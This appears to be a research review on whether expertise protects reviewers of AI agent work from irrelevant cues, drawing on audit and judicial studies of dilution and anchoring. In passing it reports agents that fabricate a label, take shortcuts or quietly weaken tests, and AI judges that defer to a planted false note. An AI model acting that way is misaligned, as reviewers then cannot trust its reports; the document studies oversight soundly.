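# Does domain expertise protect reviewers of AI agent work from irrelevant cues?

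## What an irrelevant cue is and what expertise could do about it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, to work through a task in many steps with little supervision. People review what agents produce before relying on it. They usually also see information about the work, such as who asked for it, how the agent describes it, and what an earlier reviewer concluded. This information can shift their judgement even when it has no bearing on the right answer. An organisation choosing reviewers would like to know whether people who know the subject well are less affected than people who don't.

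Suppose an engineer is deciding whether to merge an agent's change to a payments service. The change rewrites how the service retries a failed charge, and the most important question is whether the service could now charge a customer twice. The engineer has the code and the tests. The same page also shows a confident summary in which the agent reports that it checked every caller of the function, the name of the senior manager who sponsored the project, and the line "equivalent to 40 hours of work".

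### Transcripts and effort claims

The agent transcript is the fullest record of what the agent did, and includes its instructions, messages, tool calls, tool outputs and final report. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the agent developer Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state the agent left things in. For example, an agent can end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the booking database contains a reservation.

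Agent transcripts are long. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. Developers tend to rely on summaries and spot checks instead of reading the whole transcript, and an agent's own summary omits most of the work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared final reports with tool-call logs in a collection of 5,851 coding sessions and found that a report referred to about one action in eleven. That share did not depend on whether the developer later had to correct the agent.

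Reviewers also see effort claims, which can be about what the agent checked (it ran the tests, it read every caller) or how many hours a person would have needed. The engineer can look in the transcript to see whether the agent ran the tests, but nothing there can settle a claim about hours, because no person did the job. Even an accurate figure would only describe the size of the task, which is a poor guide to whether the retry logic is right. If anything, a bigger change leaves more room for mistakes.

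### The definition

Let Y stand for the answer in question, here that no customer can pay twice. Let E be the evidence the reviewer has already taken in, and C the cue. The cue is irrelevant to Y when

P(Y | E, C) = P(Y | E)

In words, once the reviewer has E, learning C should leave the probability of Y where it was. Bayes' rule gives an equivalent form that is easier to apply:

odds(Y | E, C) = odds(Y | E) × P(C | Y, E) / P(C | not-Y, E)

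The cue is irrelevant when the fraction on the right equals 1. If, among changes whose code and tests look like this one, the 40-hour line appears as often with sound changes as with faulty ones, reviewers should give it no weight. Diagnostic evidence is information for which the corresponding ratio differs from 1, so it is more likely to appear if one answer is true than if another is.

Redundant information can also satisfy the equation. A note that all tests pass is informative to a reviewer who hasn't run them but adds nothing for one who has just watched them pass. Whether the note is irrelevant therefore depends on E, and a team that hides it from a reviewer who hasn't yet run the tests withholds useful information.

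When information is weakly diagnostic, the fraction is close to 1 but not equal to it. If the fraction is 1.1, a reviewer who started at 50% should move to just over 52%. A reviewer who moves to 70% has given the information too much weight, but ignoring it would also have been a (smaller) mistake.

Misleading information is different again because it supports a false conclusion in the particular case. Code that passes its tests usually works. If the agent had quietly weakened the tests, the passing results would mislead the engineer, but it would still have been reasonable for the engineer to give them weight until learning of the change.

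Whether a cue is irrelevant depends on which question Y stands for. In a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its figures were within the accepted tolerance, but the transcript showed that it had used a single fly instead of averaging across the group. That fly's speed happened to be near the mean. The shortcut tells a reviewer nothing more about whether the figures are right if they have already been checked against the true values, but it settles whether a biologist would accept the method.

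Forensic scientists have argued over these definitions for years, and their usual test differs slightly from the one above. The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, a policy document from a US advisory body, defines information as task-irrelevant when it does not change the probability of the physical evidence, assuming either that the hypothesis is true or that it is false. The legal scholar Kaye (2015), in *Blinding Forensic Analysts to Task-irrelevant Information*, rewrote this as conditional independence: P(E | C, H) = P(E | H), where E is the evidence, C is the information, and H is either the hypothesis or its rival. By that test, a suspect's confession is irrelevant to a fingerprint examiner because it doesn't change how similar two prints should look if the suspect left them both. But the confession does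 make it more likely that the suspect left them, so it is not an irrelevant cue under the definition given here. Examiners should still avoid it, because their job is to report the strength of the prints and leave the confession to the court.

Gebharter and Sikorski (2026), in *The relevance principle from a causal perspective*, explain the problem with ignoring that division of labour. A fingerprint examiner who relies on a colleague's DNA result may well become more accurate, but a court that hears both experts then counts part of the DNA result twice. Gebharter and Sikorski add that the purely probabilistic rule fails to prevent double-counting under some causal arrangements. An earlier verdict on an agent's work raises the same problem. The next reviewer may be more accurate for taking it into account, but the manager who wanted two independent opinions gets two that are not fully independent.

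### The hard case of rank

A submitter's rank is hard to classify under this definition. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 80% of the agent-written changes submitted by principal engineers are sound, against 60% of those submitted by new graduates. Before anyone opens the code, rank makes a difference of 20 percentage points. If a quick skim then finds signs that are three times as likely in a sound change as in a faulty one, whoever submitted it, the probabilities become 92% and 82%. If a thorough review instead finds evidence that is a hundred times as likely in a sound change, they become 99.75% and 99.34%, a difference of less than half a percentage point.

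Strictly, the equation still fails by that half point. Rank multiplies the odds by the same factor at every stage, but the evidence is now so strong that this barely changes the probability. The equation would hold exactly if the reviewer had seen everything that rank was a proxy for. This would be the case if, say, principal engineers' changes were better only because they handled error paths properly, and the reviewer had checked the error paths. When a careful review ends in doubt, rank is still a fair tie-breaker unless the reviewer has seen everything it is a proxy for. In practice a reviewer rarely sees everything, since a senior colleague may know about a downstream system that nobody documented.

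A cue's relevance also depends on the stage of the work. The National Commission on Forensic Science observes that a witness statement can help an investigator decide what to collect at a crime scene, yet should play no part in interpreting a laboratory test. Similarly, rank might help a team decide how long to spend on a review, even if it should not affect how the reviewer reads a particular line. The commission also warns that people are most open to bias when the data are ambiguous and the judgement is subjective. Accurate background information also deserves the most weight under those conditions, so a single verdict will seldom show whether rank had too much influence.

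Experimenters get around this by randomly assigning labels to identical work, as Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) did with job titles in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*. Random assignment guarantees that the label carries no information about the code. Participants don't know that, so a small shift in their judgments could be a sensible habit from ordinary work.

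### Four things people call expertise

Years of experience measure time in a profession, and rank is a position in a hierarchy. Task-specific knowledge is knowledge of the exact kind of judgement at hand, which for the payments change means knowing how retries go wrong. Knowledge of the bias is awareness that an irrelevant cue, such as a claim about hours, can influence a review. A principal engineer with twenty years in graphics software has plenty of experience and rank, but may know very little about how a double charge happens.

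Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, defined expertise by the task. They gave 20 professionals, including designers, product managers and data scientists, the same agent and the same data-science assignment, which was to predict which employees would leave a company, using data that did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent made up the missing label from the same variables it then used for prediction, so its accuracy of around 90% was meaningless. Eleven of the 20 submitted notebooks contained this flaw. Participants with more data-science expertise more often broke the task down and scrutinised the agent's output, and they tended to finish less of the assignment. The sample is small, and the researchers treat the findings as hypotheses.

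That study suggests how task-specific knowledge might protect a reviewer. A reviewer who knows to look for an idempotency key, a token that lets a payment provider recognise a repeated request, may settle the double-charge question in minutes. With little uncertainty left, they would have less reason to rely on the 40-hour line.

Reviewers may find the right evidence and still defer to an irrelevant cue. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave AI judges an agent's full transcript and tools for inspecting the results, then added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. With the note, judges reversed up to 40% of the verdicts they had got right without it. In 67–75% of these reversals by the two Claude models, the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion, and then deferred to the note. People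 may behave differently, and the judges had some reason to take the note seriously because they had no way of knowing it was false. But the pattern suggests that domain knowledge could fail to protect reviewers even after they have the evidence they need.

Of the ways expertise might protect reviewers, knowing about the bias looks the weakest in theory. The National Commission on Forensic Science concludes from earlier experiments that contextual bias can operate without people being able to detect it. Even a reviewer who knows how effort claims can bias judgment may therefore fail to notice their influence, or correct for it when there is none.

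### What would count as protection

Experts may be more accurate than other reviewers and still shift just as far when a cue appears. Protection, in the sense used here, is a smaller shift among experts than among non-experts when both meet the same irrelevant cue. Statisticians call this an interaction between expertise and cue:

protection = (non-experts' shift) − (experts' shift)

The invented figures below show the share of reviewers who approve a faulty change, with and without the line about 40 hours. The two expert rows are alternative results a study might find.

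| Reviewers | Approve without the cue | Approve with the cue | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 50% | 65% | +15 points |
| Experts, no protection | 20% | 35% | +15 points |
| Experts, some protection | 20% | 24% | +4 points |

In the middle row, the experts are still much better reviewers than the non-experts. Even with the cue, they approve the faulty change less often than non-experts do without it. But the cue still raises their approval rate for the faulty change by 15 points. In the bottom row, the protection is 15 − 4 = 11 points.

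The choice of scale can change the answer. In odds, the move from 20% to 35% is a little larger than the move from 50% to 65% (the odds grow by a factor of 2.15, compared with 1.86), so the "no protection" experts are slightly more susceptible than the non-experts on that scale. Researchers need to choose the scale before they look at the results. They also need many reviewers, because with four groups of equal size, estimating the difference between two shifts takes about four times as many people as estimating the average shift with the same precision. A small study that finds no significant interaction therefore has not shown that the shifts are equal.

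*Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that people highly familiar with AI still judged arguments differently depending on a label describing who had written them. Familiarity therefore didn't make them immune to the label, but a study of one group can't measure whether it reduced the label's effect without a comparison with less familiar people.

### Three biases, and the evidence on agent transcripts

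Anchoring happens when a number or idea that someone has already seen pulls their estimate or conclusion towards it. An engineer who has just read "40 hours" may value the change more highly than one who hasn't. Dilution happens when irrelevant details presented with diagnostic evidence weaken a judgement. For example, a reviewer who has found a real fault may become less sure of it after reading three paragraphs of project history.

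Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when one's own reading of the evidence would have been better. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) saw something close to this when people used a web agent to order a pizza. One participant read in the agent's log that three items were in the cart and believed it, although the browser showed two.

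Very little research tests how irrelevant cues affect people reading agent transcripts. Most studies in which people read transcripts compare ways of displaying them. In the last of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 participants found errors faster with a redesigned display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) compares two presentations of 10 coding-agent runs, *Atlas* (2026) covers 28 review sessions split between two interfaces, and in *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people looked up facts in agent runs. A new display changes many things at once, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of a single cue.

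None of the closer studies tests whether domain expertise changes an irrelevant cue's effect on people reviewing agent work. Brown and colleagues isolated the cue, but their judges were AI models. Ma and colleagues compared people with different amounts of task knowledge but added no cue. Butler and colleagues varied a cue among human reviewers and found no significant difference in its effect between senior and junior ones. However, those reviewers read short code snippets labeled with human authors' titles, and seniority is a measure of rank that may have little to do with task-specific knowledge. Evidence on how expertise changes a cue's effect therefore has to come largely from older professions, and applying it to agent transcripts always requires an inference.

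## How auditors handle irrelevant detail

An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether investors can trust them. Like someone reviewing an agent's work, the auditor reads a lot of material that is irrelevant to the question. A client's file may serve several judgements, and evidence that matters for one is irrelevant to the rest. Since the early 1990s, accounting researchers have run experiments on whether irrelevant evidence weakens auditors' judgements, and a few have compared junior auditors with senior ones.

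### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose that 20% of reports of some kind are wrong, and that a reviewer finds a warning sign that is six times as likely in a wrong report as in a sound one. The likelihood ratio, the fraction in Bayes' rule, is then 6. The warning sign raises the odds that the report is wrong from 0.25 to 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, so the probability rises from 20% to 60%.

The reviewer then reads five details that are equally common in wrong and sound reports. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds stay at 1.5 and the probability at 60%.

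Many people seem to average the items instead of multiplying. Taken alone, the warning sign points to 60%, while a neutral detail gives no reason to leave the original 20%. A reader who gives every item equal weight ends up here:

| Neutral details read | Correct probability | Averaging reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 5 | 60% | 27% |

Real readers don't weight everything equally, but experiments find that irrelevant detail still moves their predictions toward the average. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. With only that fact, predictions were 0.58 grade points from the average of 3.0. When the description also included details such as how often the student played tennis, the distance fell to 0.32. The researchers used only extra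 details that at least 80% of a separate group had rated worthless for the prediction.

Those figures come from students who answered in confidence. Among students who expected to explain their impressions in an interview, the distance fell much further, from 0.62 to 0.11. Their written notes suggest that this happened because they worked harder and put some of that effort into finding meaning in details that had none. One took the lack of a long relationship as a sign that the student they were judging was emotionally unstable, and another decided that a cheerful person was probably superficial.

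The usual explanation for the drift, which averaging only describes, is that people judge likelihood by resemblance. An auditor has a mental picture of a fraudulent company, and Wood argues in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* that any feature missing from that picture makes the client look less like a fraud, even something as trivial as which days its staff have off. If so, the kind of detail should matter. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, concluded from two experiments that irrelevant details dilute a judgement when they fit the category badly and can strengthen it when they fit well. A reader who averaged would drift back towards 20% in both cases.

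### Fraud, accountability and time pressure

Hackenbrack (1992), in *Implications of Seemingly Irrelevant Evidence in Audit Judgment*, provided the first evidence that irrelevant information dilutes the effect of relevant evidence on auditors' judgements. Auditors read a case about a client and used a mixture of relevant and irrelevant evidence to estimate how far its risk of fraud had changed. In a separate task, they rated relevant items on their own as a baseline. The mixture shifted their assessments less than the relevant evidence alone. When the relevant evidence pointed to a higher risk, favourable or unfavourable irrelevant details about the client diluted its effect more than neutral ones did. When it pointed to a lower risk, the type of irrelevant detail made no difference.

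Auditors work in a hierarchy where someone checks almost everything they do, so the result with the accountable undergraduates was worrying. In *Accountability, the dilution effect, and conservatism in auditors' fraud judgments*, Hoffman and Patton (1997) had auditors rate the likelihood of fraud in six cases. They told some auditors that their answers would stay anonymous and others that they might have to defend them before a panel of experienced auditors. Both groups gave lower ratings when a case included irrelevant information. The accountable auditors gave higher ratings overall, but their judgements were no more diluted than those of the anonymous group. Professional caution may have stopped accountability from increasing dilution as it did among students. But Favere-Marchesi and Pincus, in *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence*, found that among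 internal auditors, who work for the organisation they examine, accountability affected both how often dilution occurred and how large it was.

In *The influence of time pressure and accountability on auditors' processing*, Glover (1997) had auditors judge eight short cases, estimating the risk that a company had misstated what its customers owed it. The auditors then judged a long case that repeated the relevant facts of one short case and added irrelevant ones. Accountability again made no difference, but auditors under time pressure showed less dilution, and Glover suggested that they had begun filtering out irrelevant details. This is a poor argument for rushing reviewers, because a hurried reader can also filter out warning signs, and Perry (2015), in *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments*, reviews several other experiments in which time pressure made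 auditors less effective.

Perry also ran an online experiment with 149 auditors and other accounting professionals. Irrelevant information lowered their high risk ratings and raised their low ones, as the dilution effect predicts. Showing them excerpts from the official auditing standards, which might have reminded them what to look at, had no consistent effect.

Wood asked 140 audit seniors, who rank below managers and partners and had an average of 38 months in the profession, to assess the risk of fraud at a textbook publisher. Those who worked through a list of fraud warning signs lowered their assessments more in response to irrelevant information than those without the list. Wood's explanation is that the list describes a fraudulent company, so auditors compare the client with that description and count anything that doesn't match in the client's favour.

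### Managers and partners

The auditors in Hackenbrack's experiment and in Hoffman and Patton's averaged no more than three and a half years of experience. Shelton (1999), in *The Effect of Experience on the Use of Irrelevant Evidence*, therefore compared audit seniors with managers and partners. Each participant read one case, with or without irrelevant information, and judged whether the company could stay in business (a going-concern judgement). Irrelevant information diluted the seniors' judgements but did not significantly change those of the managers and partners.

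Shelton's contrast between seniors and managers is the clearest sign of protection in the audit experiments, but its strength as evidence depends on the size of the gap between the two groups' shifts and that gap's margin of error. Separate significance tests for each group don't settle this. As an invented example, suppose that irrelevant details moved seniors by 12 percentage points and managers by 6, each with a margin of error of 8. The seniors' shift would be significant and the managers' would not, but the gap between them would be 6 points with a margin of about 11, which is compatible with no protection at all.

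Bhattacharjee and Moreno (2002), in *The impact of affective information on the professional judgments*, found a similar pattern with a different cue. Their auditors judged the risk that a manufacturer's inventory had become obsolete, meaning the company might be unable to sell it at full value. Some also read irrelevant information designed to make them dislike the client. Less experienced auditors who read it gave significantly higher risk ratings than those who didn't, while more experienced auditors showed no such difference. Bhattacharjee and Moreno suggest that experience changes how informative people think their emotional reactions are. Experienced auditors have presumably dealt with some unpleasant clients whose inventory was fine.

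The contrary evidence comes from an experiment with 157 internal auditors. *Not just the facts* (Giordano and Victoravich, 2024) describes how they assessed a risk at a company whose chief information officer, the executive in charge of its computer systems, was described as gregarious, described as introverted, or not described at all. Auditors who read about a gregarious executive rated the risk as less severe than the other two groups did. The introverted description made no difference, apparently because it matched what auditors already expected of someone in that job. *The Effect of Nondiagnostic Information on Internal Auditor Skepticism* (Giordano, 2023), a dissertation on this experiment, reports that the effect held regardless of the auditors' experience, gender or professional certification.

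These experiments may disagree partly because they used different tasks. Managers and partners make most going-concern judgements, so Shelton's senior group probably had more practice at that judgement as well as higher rank. Internal auditors with long careers may not have spent much of that time assessing computer controls. Rank in Shelton's experiment may therefore have been a better indicator of task-specific knowledge than experience was in Giordano's.

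The kind of cue also matters, because auditors can notice that they dislike a client and discount the feeling, but a stereotype is harder to notice. Experience could even strengthen a stereotype if, for example, most of the technology executives an auditor has met were quiet. Giordano's participants also read the description before the evidence on controls, so it may have affected how they interpreted everything they read afterwards.

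The errors also differ in direction. Dislike made junior auditors overrate a risk, which creates extra work. The gregarious executive made auditors underrate a risk, which can let a fault through, and experience did not protect them from this error.

Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017), in *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, also found no significant role for audit experience in two fraud-risk experiments in Norway. The 82 practising auditors in the second experiment averaged more than eight years in the job and included 11 partners. However, the irrelevant details shifted their judgments by an average of only around two percentage points or less, which left very little for experience to reduce. The researchers also tested experience as a control variable, which doesn't directly measure whether the details moved experienced auditors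 less than others.

Even if managers and partners ignore irrelevant information, they can still average the relevant evidence instead of adding it up. Suppose the reviewer who found the first warning sign, which raised the probability of a problem to 60%, finds a second, weaker one with a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds become 0.25 × 6 × 2 = 3, or 75%. The weaker sign alone would give only 33%, so a reviewer who averages 60% and 33% arrives at 47% and becomes less worried after finding more evidence of trouble. Lambert and Peytcheva (2020), in *When Is the Averaging Effect Present in Auditor Judgments?*, found this averaging among experienced auditors in short cases on going concern, internal controls and fraud. The auditors judged more harshly when they saw one strong piece of unfavourable evidence than when they saw it with a weaker piece. The bias was smaller when the evidence contradicted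 their first impression of the client. Because the weaker piece was relevant, this finding doesn't contradict Shelton's, but it suggests that experienced auditors may recognise irrelevant information without having learned to combine relevant evidence correctly.

### Do readers reasonably assume that everything is relevant?

Tetlock and Boettger raised an objection to their own experiment. In ordinary conversation, people expect each other to say relevant things, so a participant who learns from a researcher that a student plays tennis may sensibly conclude that tennis has something to do with grades. If so, the experiment itself causes some of the dilution, and participants make no mistake in reasoning when they trust the researcher to choose relevant facts.

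Auditors often disagree with researchers about which facts are irrelevant. After the second Norwegian experiment, Eilifsen and colleagues asked participants to classify the details they had read. Only 23 of the 110 rated all three supposedly irrelevant details as irrelevant to fraud. Experienced auditors also disagree with each other. Before the first experiment, seven audit managers had sorted 41 factors by whether they indicated fraud. They split four to three on one factor, a client trying to justify improper accounting by saying the amounts are too small to matter.

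Kemmelmeier (2004), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, tested the objection that people use irrelevant details only because they assume they are meant to. In three experiments with 259 participants, telling people to separate the useful facts from the useless ones did not reduce dilution, as it should have if the objection were right. Dilution disappeared only when participants actively removed the irrelevant items before making their judgement.

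Kemmelmeier takes this as support for the resemblance account. On that account, a detail that stays in the description affects how well the client or student fits the category, whatever the reader thinks of its value. The result counts heavily against the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't settle the argument, because someone can label a fact useless and still half suspect that it is there for a reason. Eilifsen and colleagues mention a further published exchange on the question in 2007, and they suggest that conversational assumptions might explain some of their own results. The dispute matters less for someone arranging a review, since both accounts predict that removing the details will work. Kemmelmeier adds that asking people to tell relevant details from irrelevant ones is a poor substitute for removing the irrelevant ones.

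### Answering in frequencies

Asking about counts instead of probabilities might also help. Suppose 20 of 100 reports are wrong, and the warning sign appears in 12 of the wrong ones and 8 of the 80 sound ones. Then 12 of the 20 reports with the sign are wrong, the same 60% as before. Adding a neutral detail that appears in half of all reports, wrong or sound, leaves 6 wrong reports and 4 sound ones, so the answer is visibly still 60%. Eilifsen and colleagues reasoned that counting cases is easier than manipulating probabilities and might leave people more attention for recognising what is irrelevant.

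Their first experiment had 108 participants, all graduate students and 70 of them practising auditors. Participants estimated the likelihood of fraud after reading three relevant facts, and again after three more facts that an expert panel had mostly classed as uninformative. Some answered in probabilities and some in frequencies. When the added facts were favourable to the client, estimates fell by 25 percentage points among those using probabilities and by 8 points among those using frequencies. The format made no significant difference when the added facts were neutral or unfavourable.

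The 25-point fall is less alarming than it looks because the first estimates were much too high. Those using probabilities were on average 54 points away from a benchmark of about 8%, compared with 29 points for those using frequencies. The benchmark comes from an earlier version of the case without the three relevant facts, so the right answer here was probably somewhat higher. The probability group still had further to fall, and the irrelevant praise may have moved some of them closer to the right answer by accident, so less dilution doesn't always mean a more accurate judgement.

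The second experiment used details that were more plainly irrelevant, and the benefit of using frequencies nearly vanished. With flattering details, the average estimate rose by 0.9 points in the probability group and fell by 0.5 in the frequency group. Eilifsen and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the probability group had moved in the opposite direction to dilution, so there was hardly any dilution to reduce. The difference was no longer significant when they compared only the size of the shifts. Frequencies look worth using for estimates in general, because they brought first estimates closer to the benchmark in both experiments, but only one moderately encouraging result supports using them to reduce dilution.

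### A warning sign in a long transcript

None of these auditors was reading an agent transcript, so applying the findings to agents is an inference. Suppose one line in the transcript for the payments change shows that the test for double charges timed out and the agent moved on without rerunning it. Several hundred other lines around it describe opening files, installing packages and tidying the formatting. If dilution carries over, an engineer who notices the timeout will worry less about it than if they had read that line alone. Shelton's results give some reason to hope that an engineer with long experience judging payment code would be less affected.

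Transcripts differ from the experimental cases in ways that could matter. The auditors had only a modest amount to read, whereas an engineer may never reach the line about the timeout. Dilution experiments do not test that kind of search failure. Also, nobody selected the lines of a transcript for the reader, so the reader has less reason to assume that each one is relevant. An agent's final summary is selected text, so it resembles the experimental cases more closely than the raw log does.

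Lynch (2017), in *The Effects of Irrelevant Information and Minor Errors in Client Documents*, studied a task closer to reading a raw log. In the experiment, 97 public accountants reviewed a client's own records, some of which contained irrelevant information. The extra information did not dilute their estimates of how likely a misstatement was, but it led them to ask for larger samples to check. Reviewers of transcripts might likewise stay concerned about the timeout but spend extra time checking things that didn't need it.

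Kemmelmeier's finding suggests an easy precaution, though nobody has tested it on transcripts. The engineer could copy the line about the timeout, and anything else relevant to double charges, into an empty document and decide how serious the problem is before going back to the rest of the transcript.

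## How judges handle arbitrary numbers and facts they must disregard

Judges ought to be better than auditors at ignoring irrelevant information, because that is part of their job. Rules of evidence tell them what to disregard, and many have years of practice. But they also have to turn cases into numbers, such as months in prison or dollars in damages. Most experiments on judges test this step by attaching different, supposedly meaningless numbers to the same case and comparing the answers.

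Judges' decisions vary widely even without arbitrary numbers. Englich's (2006) review of this research, *Blind or Biased?*, reports that experienced judges who read identical case materials about a shoplifter chose anything from acquittal to fifteen months in prison.

### How a number pulls a judgement

Researchers often measure anchoring by giving one group a high number and another a low one. The anchoring index compares the gap between the groups' answers with the gap between their anchors:

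anchoring index = (average estimate after high anchor − average estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. If experts and non-experts see the same anchors, the protection from expertise is the non-experts' index minus the experts'.

The oldest explanation of anchoring is insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor and adjust only until they reach a plausible answer. Suppose a judge would accept any sentence from 4 to 8 months for a shoplifter. The judge would stop at 4 months after starting from 3, and at 8 after starting from 9, so the index is (8 − 4) / (9 − 3), or 0.67. For a judge who would accept only 5.5 to 6.5 months, it is 1/6, or 0.17. If this account is right, expertise protects people when it narrows the range of answers they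 find plausible.

A rival explanation, selective accessibility, is that considering a number makes arguments for it easier to recall. A judge who considers whether nine months is too much looks for reasons why it might be right, such as a long record of theft, and those reasons then come to mind more easily. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, found some support for this, as incriminating arguments came to mind more readily after a high anchor than after a low one. Expertise might not help here, because someone who knows more law can presumably think of more arguments for any number.

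A third possibility is that anchors distort how people use a scale without changing their underlying judgement. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, favour this account and describe supporting experiments by Frederick and Mochon. People who had just estimated a raccoon's weight gave lower estimates for a giraffe's. But when they were asked how many grand pianos would weigh as much as the giraffe, estimating the raccoon's weight first made no difference. The first estimate seemed to change their sense of what a pound was without changing how heavy they imagined the giraffe to be.

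Psychologists have not settled on an explanation for anchoring. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, cast doubt on the account based on recall. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, regard that account as refuted. Their four experiments, with 898 participants, also went against the theory that people adjust too little from the anchor, because those with less time to adjust were no more anchored than others.

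Anchoring itself is much better established. *Replicating Epley and Gilovich* (2022) reports three replications with 653 participants, which found robust anchoring but no detectable effect of warning people about it. This is evidence against the idea that knowing about the bias protects reviewers from it.

### A journalist, a random number and a pair of dice

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested German legal professionals with numbers that they had progressively less reason to treat as informative. In the first experiment, a journalist asked whether the sentence in a rape case would be higher or lower than either one year or three years. Participants who heard the higher number gave longer sentences.

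A journalist might know something about the case, so the next experiment ruled that out. Judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were clearly told that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. Those who saw nine months still gave longer sentences.

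Some participants may not have believed that the number was random, so in the third experiment they produced it themselves by throwing dice. The dice were loaded to give three or nine. Participants wrote the result into their own questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand, said whether it was too low, too high or about right, and then chose a sentence. Although 79% called the number irrelevant to their decision, those who had rolled a three gave about 5.3 months on average, and those who had rolled a nine gave about 7.8. The anchoring index is therefore

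(7.8 − 5.3) / (9 − 3) = 2.5 / 6 ≈ 0.42

In other words, a number from a pair of dice moved sentences by about two-fifths of the distance between the two possible rolls.

Englich describes the dice throwers as junior lawyers with some initial experience of criminal courts, though people often retell this as an experiment on judges. The table gives the size of each effect in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers vary within a group. The figures come from *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies.

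| Source of the number | Participants | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist's question | 42 legal professionals | 0.83 |
| Demand described as random | 39 judges and prosecutors | 0.71 |
| Dice | 52 junior lawyers | 0.80 |

### Does legal experience reduce anchoring?

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack concluded that neither expertise nor experience reduced the effect. The table seems to support this, since the experienced judges and prosecutors moved nearly as far as the junior lawyers. But the samples are so small that the 0.09 gap between those two groups has a margin of error of nearly 0.9. The results are compatible with experience giving no protection, giving a good deal of it, or making the effect stronger.

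No one seems to have published a repeat of the dice experiment. The closest study, *Moody experts* (Englich and Soder, 2009), used the same shoplifting case and the same two demands. Its 163 participants were junior lawyers and students of subjects other than law. Before choosing a sentence, each spent about ten minutes describing a happy or a sad event from their own life. The last column of the table is calculated from the averages Englich and Soder report.

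| Group | Average after 3-month demand | Average after 9-month demand | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, sad | 4.85 months | 7.44 months | 0.43 |
| Lawyers, happy | 5.42 months | 8.60 months | 0.53 |
| Students, sad | 3.07 months | 6.19 months | 0.52 |
| Students, happy | 5.02 months | 5.28 months | 0.04 |

The demand influenced the lawyers whatever their mood, but it hardly affected the happy students. The index averages 0.48 for lawyers and 0.28 for students across the two moods, which puts protection at about −0.20. The overall difference between lawyers and students was not statistically significant, so this isn't good evidence that legal training makes anchoring worse. The result does count against the idea that a law degree and some time in court remove anchoring.

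Englich and Soder presented the number as an ordinary demand from a prosecutor and did not say that it was random. This complicates the comparison between lawyers and students, because lawyers know that prosecutors usually have reasons for what they ask and so had more cause to take the number seriously.

The lawyers were also more confident than the students, rating their certainty at 6.4 out of 9 compared with 4.8. Englich describes a similar pattern in earlier experiments, where experienced judges followed a sentence proposed by a first-year computer science student. The judges differed from junior lawyers only in feeling surer of their equally biased decisions. A reviewer's confidence therefore seems a poor guide to whether an irrelevant number has affected their judgement.

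The meta-analysis by Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants, 2,177 of whom counted as legal professionals. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies that compared people who saw an anchor with people who saw none, and 0.91 in studies that compared a high anchor with a low one. Both averages may be somewhat too high, because the researchers found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished.

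The researchers expected professionals to be less anchored than laypeople, but found only preliminary evidence that legal expertise matters. Few of the studies tested both groups on the same case, so a difference between the groups across studies could come from the cases or the anchors. The professional group also included 244 law students.

### Months, caps, case order and a television award

The dice experiment feels artificial, and Rachlinski and colleagues suspected that some participants hadn't taken it seriously. They looked for irrelevant numbers that could plausibly come up in a courtroom and tested their effect on more than 600 trial judges at conferences in the United States, Canada and the Netherlands.

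In the simplest experiment, judges sentenced a man who had stabbed another customer to death in a bar. Half had to answer in years and half in months. The average sentence was 9.7 years in the first group and 66.4 months, or 5.5 years, in the second. Some American states use months for minor crimes and years for serious ones, so judges could have taken the unit as a sign of how serious the crime was. Rachlinski and colleagues doubt this, because the whole range of sentences shifted and every experienced judge knows that manslaughter is serious.

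A second experiment used legal limits on damages. Canadian judges set damages for a man with lasting headaches and a stiff neck after a road accident. All of them knew that Canada caps such awards, but only half were reminded of the exact cap, which was then between about $332,000 and $367,000. The median award was $57,500 without the reminder and $85,000 with it. In a similar case, a $750,000 cap raised the median award among newly elected New York judges from $100,000 to $250,000.

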